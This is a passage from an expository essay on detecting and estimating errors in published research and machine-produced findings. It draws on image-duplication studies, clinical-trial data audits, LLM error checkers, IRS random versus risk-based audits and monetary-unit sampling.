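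A journal can find more errors by organising its own search. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) examined 960 papers from Molecular and Cellular Biology and found duplicated images in 59. The journal corrected 41 of those papers, retracted five and took no action on 13. The five retractions are 0.5 percent of the papers examined, about four times the general retraction rate that Venturini and colleagues found for 2021, even though the search covered only one kind of fault. With only five cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 percent.

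Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018) describes an attempt to extend these results to all of biomedicine. If 3.8 percent of the 8.8 million papers published from 2009 to 2016 contain a problem image, and 10.6 percent of those deserve retraction, then about 35,000 papers should be retracted, with a stated range of 6,584 to 86,911. But the 3.8 percent comes from papers that contained the term "Western blot", a laboratory method that produces photographs of protein bands, and many biomedical papers have no such photographs. The figure for duplicated images is therefore probably too high, though the number of papers that deserve retraction for any reason could still exceed it.

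The recent paper *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies of subarachnoid hemorrhage* (a kind of bleeding around the brain) began with an inspection of the Western blots in 80 randomly chosen articles. The researchers found duplications immediately, and when they looked more closely at the same articles, they found duplicates among other types of image too. They report that problems were common in this literature and that publishers corrected few of them.

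### Errors that no reader could see

Some errors don't show in the published paper, however many people read it. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, examined 526 clinical trials that researchers had submitted between 2017 and 2020. He had the spreadsheet of individual patients' data for 153 trials and only the manuscript for the other 373. He published a comparison of the two groups in 2021.

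| | Trials | With false data | Too false to trust at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Manuscript only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

In the spreadsheets he could see, for example, blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another, that he could not have seen in a table of averages.

The gap exaggerates the benefit of seeing the data, because the journal did not request spreadsheets at random. At first it asked for them when a trial looked suspicious, and later when a trial came from a country that submitted many. Still, if Carlisle's judgements were right, at least 73 of 526 trials, or 14 percent, had false data, counting only the six cases he noticed among the 373 manuscripts. Carlisle rejected the trials in the last column, which he called "zombies", but Nature reported in 2023 that most of them had since appeared in other journals.

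More readers would not have helped much here, since every reader of the manuscript sees the same table of averages. The saved code and data are the equivalent of the spreadsheet for machine-produced findings. A producer that keeps them private limits what even a very large audience can find.

### Language models as error hunters

Language models have made it easy to search whole collections of papers for many kinds of mistake at once. In *To Err Is Human* (late 2025), Federico Bianchi, James Zou and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers from leading AI conferences. The checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper for NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 for NeurIPS 2025. Human experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83 percent. Most were minor. The rise could partly reflect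 longer papers, which have more places for an error.

Precision was lower in another project, YesNoError, which had run models over more than 37,000 papers by March 2025. According to a Nature news report that month, the research-integrity specialist Nick Brown checked 40 of its flags and judged 14 false. He thought most of the problems it found concerned writing. Neither check shows how many errors the models missed, because people reviewed only what the models had flagged.

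The table compares what four searches found with what journals did about it. The last row is the audit of invented references described earlier.

| Set searched | Papers with the fault | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 20,621 papers with Western blots | 3.8% | Journals left most unchanged for at least five years |
| 960 papers in one biology journal | 6.1% | The journal corrected 41 and retracted 5 of 59 |
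| 526 trials submitted to Anaesthesia | At least 14% | Most of the worst ones appeared elsewhere |
| Nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers | About 0.1% | Publishers had corrected or retracted 1.6% |

In three of these four cases, most of the errors found were never flagged on the papers themselves, where a warning would help readers more than a private record does. Finding errors and getting them corrected are separate jobs, and often nobody is assigned to the second either.

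### Attention without correction

Findings can keep their influence after failing to replicate, which suggests that important work does not always attract effective checking. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average than papers that succeeded. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12 percent of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results.

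The size of the gap is uncertain. Citation counts are very uneven, so a few famous papers can shift an average a lot. The gap was widest among the experiments from Nature and Science, where only eight had failed. The 2022 study of citations mentioned earlier found no sign that failed work is cited more.

The evidence that failed replications go unnoticed is stronger. Paul von Hippel tracked citations to 98 articles from the 2015 psychology replication project and reported in 2022 that failing to replicate reduced an article's citations by only 5 to 9 percent compared with replicating successfully, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Formal retraction has a much larger effect. Furman, Jensen and Murray found that citations dropped sharply after retraction and stayed low. Some users still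 miss the notice, and Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* gives one count.

Most people who cite a paper want to use or mention it, and very few rework its analysis. A famous finding can therefore have thousands of readers and still be wrong for years.

### Paying people to find errors

Some institutions have tried paying for the error checking that readers otherwise do for free. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long sent small cheques to people who find mistakes in his books. In 2024, psychologists at the University of Bern started ERROR, a project that applies the idea to influential published papers. It offers a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine a paper and its data, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for finding serious errors. Authors who agree to take part also receive a small payment, which increases if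 the reviewer finds little wrong.

ERROR began with 250,000 francs and planned to cover 100 papers in four years, or about 2,500 francs per paper. At that price, reviewing the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release would cost about 1.8 million francs, assuming a proof takes no longer to check than a psychology paper. The first completed review, of a 2018 psychology paper, found only minor errors. The project finished only a handful of reviews in its first year, too few to estimate an error rate. Reviews also require the authors' cooperation, and those who doubt their own work have good reason to decline.

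The flat fee is important because few experts would check a proof for the bounty alone. If 5 percent of findings contain a serious error and a reviewer earns 2,500 francs only for finding one, a careful reading that takes a day and a half earns 125 francs on average. Without the fee, the bounty would attract people to findings where errors are easy to spot and leave the hard proofs to the few who were going to read them anyway.

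### What prominence would miss in machine output

Readers catch some errors in prominent work, but nobody has measured what share. The following example assumes 10,000 machine-produced findings, 5 percent of them wrong, and invented but generous rates of public checking.

| Findings | Number | Wrong | Chance that the public catches an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
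| Used by specialists | 900 | 45 | 20% | 9 |
| Hardly read | 9,000 | 450 | 1% | 4.5 |

The public catches 18 of 500 errors, or less than 4 percent. If an error does 100 units of damage in a famous finding, 10 in a specialist one and 1 elsewhere, those 18 account for 39 percent of the potential damage. So the claim that important errors surface by themselves is partly right in this example, provided people catch them before the damage is done, which they often would not with a typical delay of two years.

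The example also helps a team decide what to read first. After public checking, an average famous finding still carries 0.5 units of expected damage, compared with 0.4 for a specialist finding and 0.05 for one that hardly anyone reads. The team should therefore start with the famous findings. If the public catches more than 92 percent of the errors in famous findings, the specialist ones become the better choice. The obscure findings come last either way, unless they share a fault with something more important.

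Public checking may be weaker for machine output than for human papers. Scientists have rivals who gain from refuting their claims, but when hundreds of a model's results are released in one day, few people stand to gain from refuting any one of them. But a company that controls its own repository can correct a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did in October, without years of correspondence with a journal.

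To measure how many errors the public misses, a team would need to know how often people opened each finding and, for every correction, who found the error and what led them to it. Downloads are only a rough guide to how much a finding has been studied, because most people who open a proof don't study it. The team would also need to study a random sample of the findings that hardly anyone had opened. Suppose it studies 300 of the 9,000 findings in this group and finds 15 wrong. That suggests about 450 errors in the group, with a plausible range of about 255 to 730. If the public record shows four corrections for the group, readers have caught roughly 0.5 to 1.6 percent of the errors.

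## Can risk-based selection stay accurate without random audits?

Tax authorities choose most of the returns they examine by risk, and some also audit a small random sample. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has done both since the 1960s, apart from a break in the 1990s. Its records are some of the best evidence on whether risk scores need random audits as well.

### How the IRS scores returns

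In fiscal year 2025 the IRS closed 497,621 audits and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. It processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns that year, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026). Even if every audit had been of an individual, the number of audits would equal about 0.3 percent of the number of returns. Audit rates were higher for people with very high incomes. For 2021 returns, the IRS audited 6.6 percent of people who reported $10 million or more and 0.9 percent of those who reported $1 million to $5 million.

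The IRS begins with random research audits, which it now runs as the National Research Program. It groups individual returns by features such as income, self-employment and tax credits, then draws some at random from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit usually covers a few issues.

Statisticians then use the results to fit a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. It combines the entries on a return into a score that separates returns likely to need a large correction from the others. A new return with a high score is more likely to get an ordinary audit. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS does not use the results of ordinary audits to fit this formula, so the score depends on the random ones. The IRS also selects returns in other ways, and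 keeps most of the details confidential.

Published figures attribute $19.1 billion of the $26.8 billion to field audits and $7.7 billion to audits by mail (Taxgirl, 2026, for the mail figure). A simulation by Henderson and colleagues, described below, gives a better comparison of random and targeted selection. In that simulation, choosing returns by predicted underpayment found 3.4 times as much tax as choosing the same number at random.

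### Cuts to the random sample

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress, gives the size of the research programme over two decades.

| Tax year | Research audits | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random |
| 2015 | 14,200 | Random |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Random |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 5,500 random, 2,500 targeted |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Random |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 random, 2,500 targeted |

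The random part of the 2021 sample was about a tenth the size of the 2015 sample. If the two designs were equally efficient, the margin of error would be about three times as wide. The loss of precision is worse for small groups. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for working people on low and middle incomes, and it now includes fewer than 500.

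The IRS hopes to make up some of the loss with AI models. Before drawing the 1,500, it uses them to sort returns by how much it might learn from each about new kinds of underpayment, but every return keeps some chance of selection. It then picks the other 2,500 because their predicted corrections are high. The IRS sensibly tested the old and new methods side by side on 2019 returns, but it abandoned the old method before it had the results.

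Examiners also miss a lot of underreported tax, even in random audits. Random audits for 2014 to 2016 found that individuals underreported about $145 billion in tax a year. The IRS raised this estimate to $278 billion with a statistical adjustment for what examiners had failed to detect. If the adjustment is right, the audits caught only about half of the missing tax, even though they checked returns nearly line by line. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why.

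The IRS ran no large random study of individuals between its audits of 1988 and 2001 returns, so it had to score returns with a formula fitted to increasingly old data. Tax law, budgets and staffing also changed in those years, so we can't tell from this episode how quickly such a score goes out of date by itself.

Ordinary audits have recently fallen too. IRS examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that audit revenue fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year and that the IRS started about 30 percent fewer audits of individuals. The counts in Taxgirl imply a smaller drop of about 21 percent, from 387,000 to 307,000.

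### What a score's own selections leave out

Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs a month. A team reads the 300 with the highest risk scores and retrains the scoring system on the errors it finds. The developer then updates the model, and the new version starts to mishandle limits in 3 percent of its proofs. If those proofs get low scores, the team never reads them. The scoring system still flags plenty of the old errors, so it seems to work well, but retraining it on proofs selected by score adds no examples of the new error.

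Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, in which people learn the right answer only for cases that an earlier rule selected. The problem gets worse if the team records unread proofs as sound, because the team then trains the score on about 300 false labels a month from the new error alone. Reading 75 random proofs a month would give the team a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one example of the error and a 66 percent chance of seeing two or more.

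Some newer IRS models avoid training on past audits. They use current returns to work out how the entries normally relate, then flag returns that deviate. But an unusual return may be honest, and only an audit can show whether it is. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, found that the agency had no adequate process for checking whether these models, once in use, outperformed the older methods. In a pilot of one model, auditors found more tax per hour but also audited more people who owed nothing extra.

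TIGTA recommended using audit results to refine the models. For example, the IRS could look at problems that examiners found but a model hadn't flagged. This would show what the model misses on the returns it selects, but not what it misses on the rest.

IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency is using technology to target audits more efficiently, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). He may be right, but testing his claim requires a comparison with returns that the technology did not choose, and the agency has fewer people to make that comparison. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time.

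### A disparity that random audits helped to explain

A score can also accurately predict the wrong thing. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, using two methods that should bracket the true difference in audit rates. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Among people who claimed the EITC, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4.

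Ordinary audits revealed this gap but could not explain it, because they show underpayment only on the returns the IRS chose. Elzayn and colleagues therefore used nearly 72,000 random audits of returns for 2010 to 2014. When they divided EITC claimants into ten groups by underpaid tax, Black claimants had a higher audit rate in every group, so larger underpayments alone could not explain the gap.

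They then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing EITC returns. Selecting those with the largest overclaimed credits, which is close to the IRS's stated aim, led to more audits of Black claimants. Selecting those with the most underpaid tax of any kind would have led to a lower audit rate for Black claimants than for others. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they seemed to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Counting only the overclaimed credit left out most of what they owed.

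Much of the disparity therefore comes from the choice of target, though Elzayn and colleagues also found signs that the prediction model contributed. Changing the target would recover more tax, but each audit would cost more because business income is harder to check by mail than a claim about a child.

If a team chose proofs for people to study using a score trained to predict invented references, which software can easily confirm, readers would see many proofs with careless references and few well-referenced proofs with a false lemma. More data about references would not correct this. Reading random proofs in full could, because readers would record every kind of error they found.

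### Finding errors and estimating their number together

Henderson and colleagues, whose team included IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could both recover tax and estimate the total underpaid. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014. They knew the correction to every return, so they could hide the results and test what different selection rules would have found. Each year a rule could pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and its results arrived a year late. All the rules chose at random for the first two years.

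Their own rule, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, works in four steps:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts the correction for each return from about 500 items of information.
2. A formula turns the predictions into weights. One setting controls how strongly the weights favour high predictions.
3. The program groups returns with similar weights, picks a group with a probability proportional to its average weight, and draws a return at random from that group. It repeats this until the budget runs out.
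4. The Horvitz–Thompson method, described earlier, turns the results into an estimate for all returns.

Suppose three groups of 1,000 proofs each have average weights of 1, 2 and 5, and a team can read 80 proofs. If it chose proofs in proportion to their weights, it would read about 10, 20 and 50 from the three groups. Each error it found would then count as 100, 50 or 20 errors, depending on the group.

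The table shows the main results. "Bias" is how far the estimate of average underpayment was off on average, and "spread" is how much it varied between repeated runs. The last column counts audits that changed the tax by less than $200.

| Rule | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
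| Highest predictions plus 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| The same, estimate from the random part alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, although the differences among the four targeted rules could be due to chance. In this test, the score remained useful for finding underpayment without new random audits, which is evidence against the claim that such a score must quickly fail. But the model had data from two years of random audits, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that the natural variety of returns and the model's mistakes caused some accidental exploration. They warn that this may not be enough in a larger population.

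The estimates were affected much more. Without continuing random audits, they were off by 16 percent on average, and giving a tenth of the audits to random selection cut this to 6 percent. Henderson and colleagues prefer their own rule because it guarantees an unbiased estimate, which matters for federal agencies. But its estimates varied so widely that the mixed rule with a model-based estimate was closer to the truth in a typical run, with an error of roughly 10 percent compared with 25. However, the researchers could measure the mixed rule's bias only because they already knew every answer, and a team with thousands of unread proofs would not know how large its own bias was.

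### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

In *monetary-unit sampling*, financial auditors select individual dollars at random and examine the invoices that contain them, so invoices with more money at stake are more likely to be examined.

Say a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million, and the auditor can accept a total overstatement of up to $300,000. The auditor divides $300,000 by 3, the figure from the rule of three, to get an interval of $100,000. From a random starting point, the auditor then selects every 100,000th dollar on the list, 100 in all, and examines the invoices that contain them. A $1,000 invoice has a 1 percent chance of being examined, a $50,000 invoice has a 50 percent chance, and the auditor is certain to examine any invoice of $100,000 or more.

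If all the selected invoices are correct, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the total overstatement is no more than $300,000. Suppose instead that one invoice says $20,000 and should say $15,000. It is overstated by a quarter of its stated amount, so the best estimate of the total overstatement is a quarter of the $100,000 interval, or $25,000. The upper limit rises to about $344,000, which is more than the auditor can accept, so the auditor would do more testing or ask the company to correct its books.

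A team could sample uses of findings in the same way. If later work relies on the findings in a collection 30,000 times, the team could study the finding behind every hundredth use. If all of those findings were sound, the team could say with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of the uses rest on a wrong finding. This would take 300 readings, or fewer if some findings came up repeatedly.

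The method is poor at detecting understated amounts. An invoice missing from the books has no recorded dollars to select, so auditors need other tests to find such errors. Likewise, a finding that nobody uses yet would have no chance of selection, even if it later became important.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, also chooses most of the audits it inspects by risk and some at random. In 2023 its inspectors found that, in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That figure can't be applied to all audits, because inspectors had looked mainly where they expected trouble. Results for the random selections alone would be a better guide to the overall rate, but a firm may have too few of them in one year for a useful estimate.

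### Whether random audits deter

Random audits may also improve work that nobody checks, if people take more care because they might be next. Henrik Kleven and colleagues tested this in a 2011 study in Denmark. The tax authority randomly divided more than 40,000 taxpayers into two groups and thoroughly audited one group. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said the chance was 50 percent.

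People who had been audited reported more income the following year, and so did people who received a letter. The increase came from income that they reported themselves, where they had room to cheat. Audits and letters had little effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authorities, because hardly anyone had misstated it.

Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. In 2018, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan reported that corruption was about 8 percent lower in municipalities that had already been audited. They attributed most of the effect to the risk of legal penalties. The government later added risk-based selection and kept the lottery.

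You and colleagues want scientific conferences and journals to audit a small random share of the papers they accept, for example by rerunning the code or checking a theorem. In their model, authors divide their effort between sound work and a good appearance. They put a share e into sound work and choose it to maximise

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f is the return on sound work, q is the chance that reviewers really check a paper, and γ is the return on appearance when they don't. Suppose f(e) = 2e − e². If q is 0.2 and γ is 1.5, authors do best by putting 40 percent of their effort into sound work. If AI writing tools double γ to 3, the best share is zero, and it stays at zero until reviewers check more than a third of papers.

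This supports checking more papers before acceptance, but it does not show that rare audits afterwards would deter anyone. Audits deter only if the chance of an audit multiplied by the author's loss from failing it exceeds the gain from cutting corners. If a venue audits 2 percent of papers, the loss must be more than 50 times the gain. You and colleagues also want audits to be corrective instead of punitive, with results published as additions to the paper. A public correction might hurt an author's reputation enough to deter, but the Brazilian evidence suggests that penalties matter. The audits would still be worth doing to estimate how many accepted papers fail a proper check.

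### Deterrence when an AI wrote the finding

The prospect of a random audit can make a company that sells or publishes machine-produced findings more careful, as it can a taxpayer. If a journal or customer will check 75 randomly chosen findings and publish the number of errors, the company has a reason to check everything before release. It has less reason if errors have no consequences for it or if it can predict which findings will be chosen.

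An embarrassing report to a developer changes the model's behaviour only if the developer then changes the model's instructions or training. Developers could test the effect of instructions with an experiment like the one that used the Danish letters. They would tell the model on a random half of tasks that an expert will check its answer, have graders mark all the answers without knowing which tasks included the warning, and compare the error rates. If the warning cut the error rate from 10 to 5 percent, about 430 graded answers in each half would usually be enough to show it. Detecting a drop from 5 to 4 percent would take more than 6,000 in each half, which is practical only where grading is cheap.

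Training a model on audit results can improve it, but it can also make later audits less informative. Suppose 4 percent of a model's findings contain errors that auditors can recognise, and another 1 percent contain errors they can't. The developer trains the model to avoid the errors that auditors reported, and the recognisable kind falls to 0.4 percent while the other kind stays the same. The audited error rate has fallen tenfold, but the true rate has fallen only from 5 to 1.4 percent. The share of errors that auditors catch has dropped from 80 percent to less than 30 percent.

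The earlier estimate remains valid for the earlier findings, but the team needs a new random sample for the retrained model and a new estimate of its readers' catch rate. The team can also withhold some audit results from the developer. This protects against a model that has learned the particular audited cases, but it does not help with errors that no auditor recognises. For those, the team needs a different check, such as asking an expert to derive a result without seeing the model's proof.

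### Dividing 300 readings

A team with time to read 300 findings has to decide how many to choose by highest score and how many at random. In the table, the collection has 10,000 findings, and 40 percent of the 300 highest-scoring findings are wrong, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The team draws its random picks from the findings it has not already chosen by score. The last column shows the chance that those picks include at least one example of a low-scoring type of error that affects 1 percent of these remaining findings.

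| High scores | Random picks | Errors caught | Upper limit on the rest if all random picks are clean | Chance of meeting the hidden class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 120 | None | 0% |
| 225 | 75 | 92 | About 4% | 53% |
| 150 | 150 | 64 | 2% | 78% |
| 0 | 300 | 9 | 1% | 95% |

With the 225–75 split, the team misses about 28 errors that it would otherwise have caught. Even if the random audit finds no errors, the error rate in the rest of the collection could still be as high as about 4 percent, or nearly 400 wrong findings, so one round doesn't give a precise error rate. Four error-free audits would lower that limit to 1 percent, but only if the model and the type of problem stayed the same throughout.

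The random picks are more valuable for discovering what the score misses. The hidden class contains about 98 findings. If readers can recognise the fault from one example and search for it, a 53 percent chance of meeting it means about 52 errors caught on average. In a single round, the 75 random readings therefore increase the expected number of errors caught if there is more than about an even chance that such a class exists. If the fault would otherwise continue for ten rounds, the team gives up about 280 errors over that time and can expect to catch roughly 890 in return. The advantage shrinks if readers need several examples to see the pattern.

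The right split therefore depends on how often new kinds of error appear, how long they last, and how easily readers can turn one example into a search. A team could estimate all three by replaying past selections, as Henderson and colleagues did. It would need proofs from several successive versions of a model, with every error already known. Formal proofs are convenient to start with because Lean can mark thousands of attempts as valid or invalid without expert time. The team would hide those marks, try different splits round by round, and see which one found the most errors. It would then have to repeat the test on a smaller set of proofs that experts had read in full, because attempts that Lean rejects may fail for different reasons than faulty proofs written in ordinary prose.
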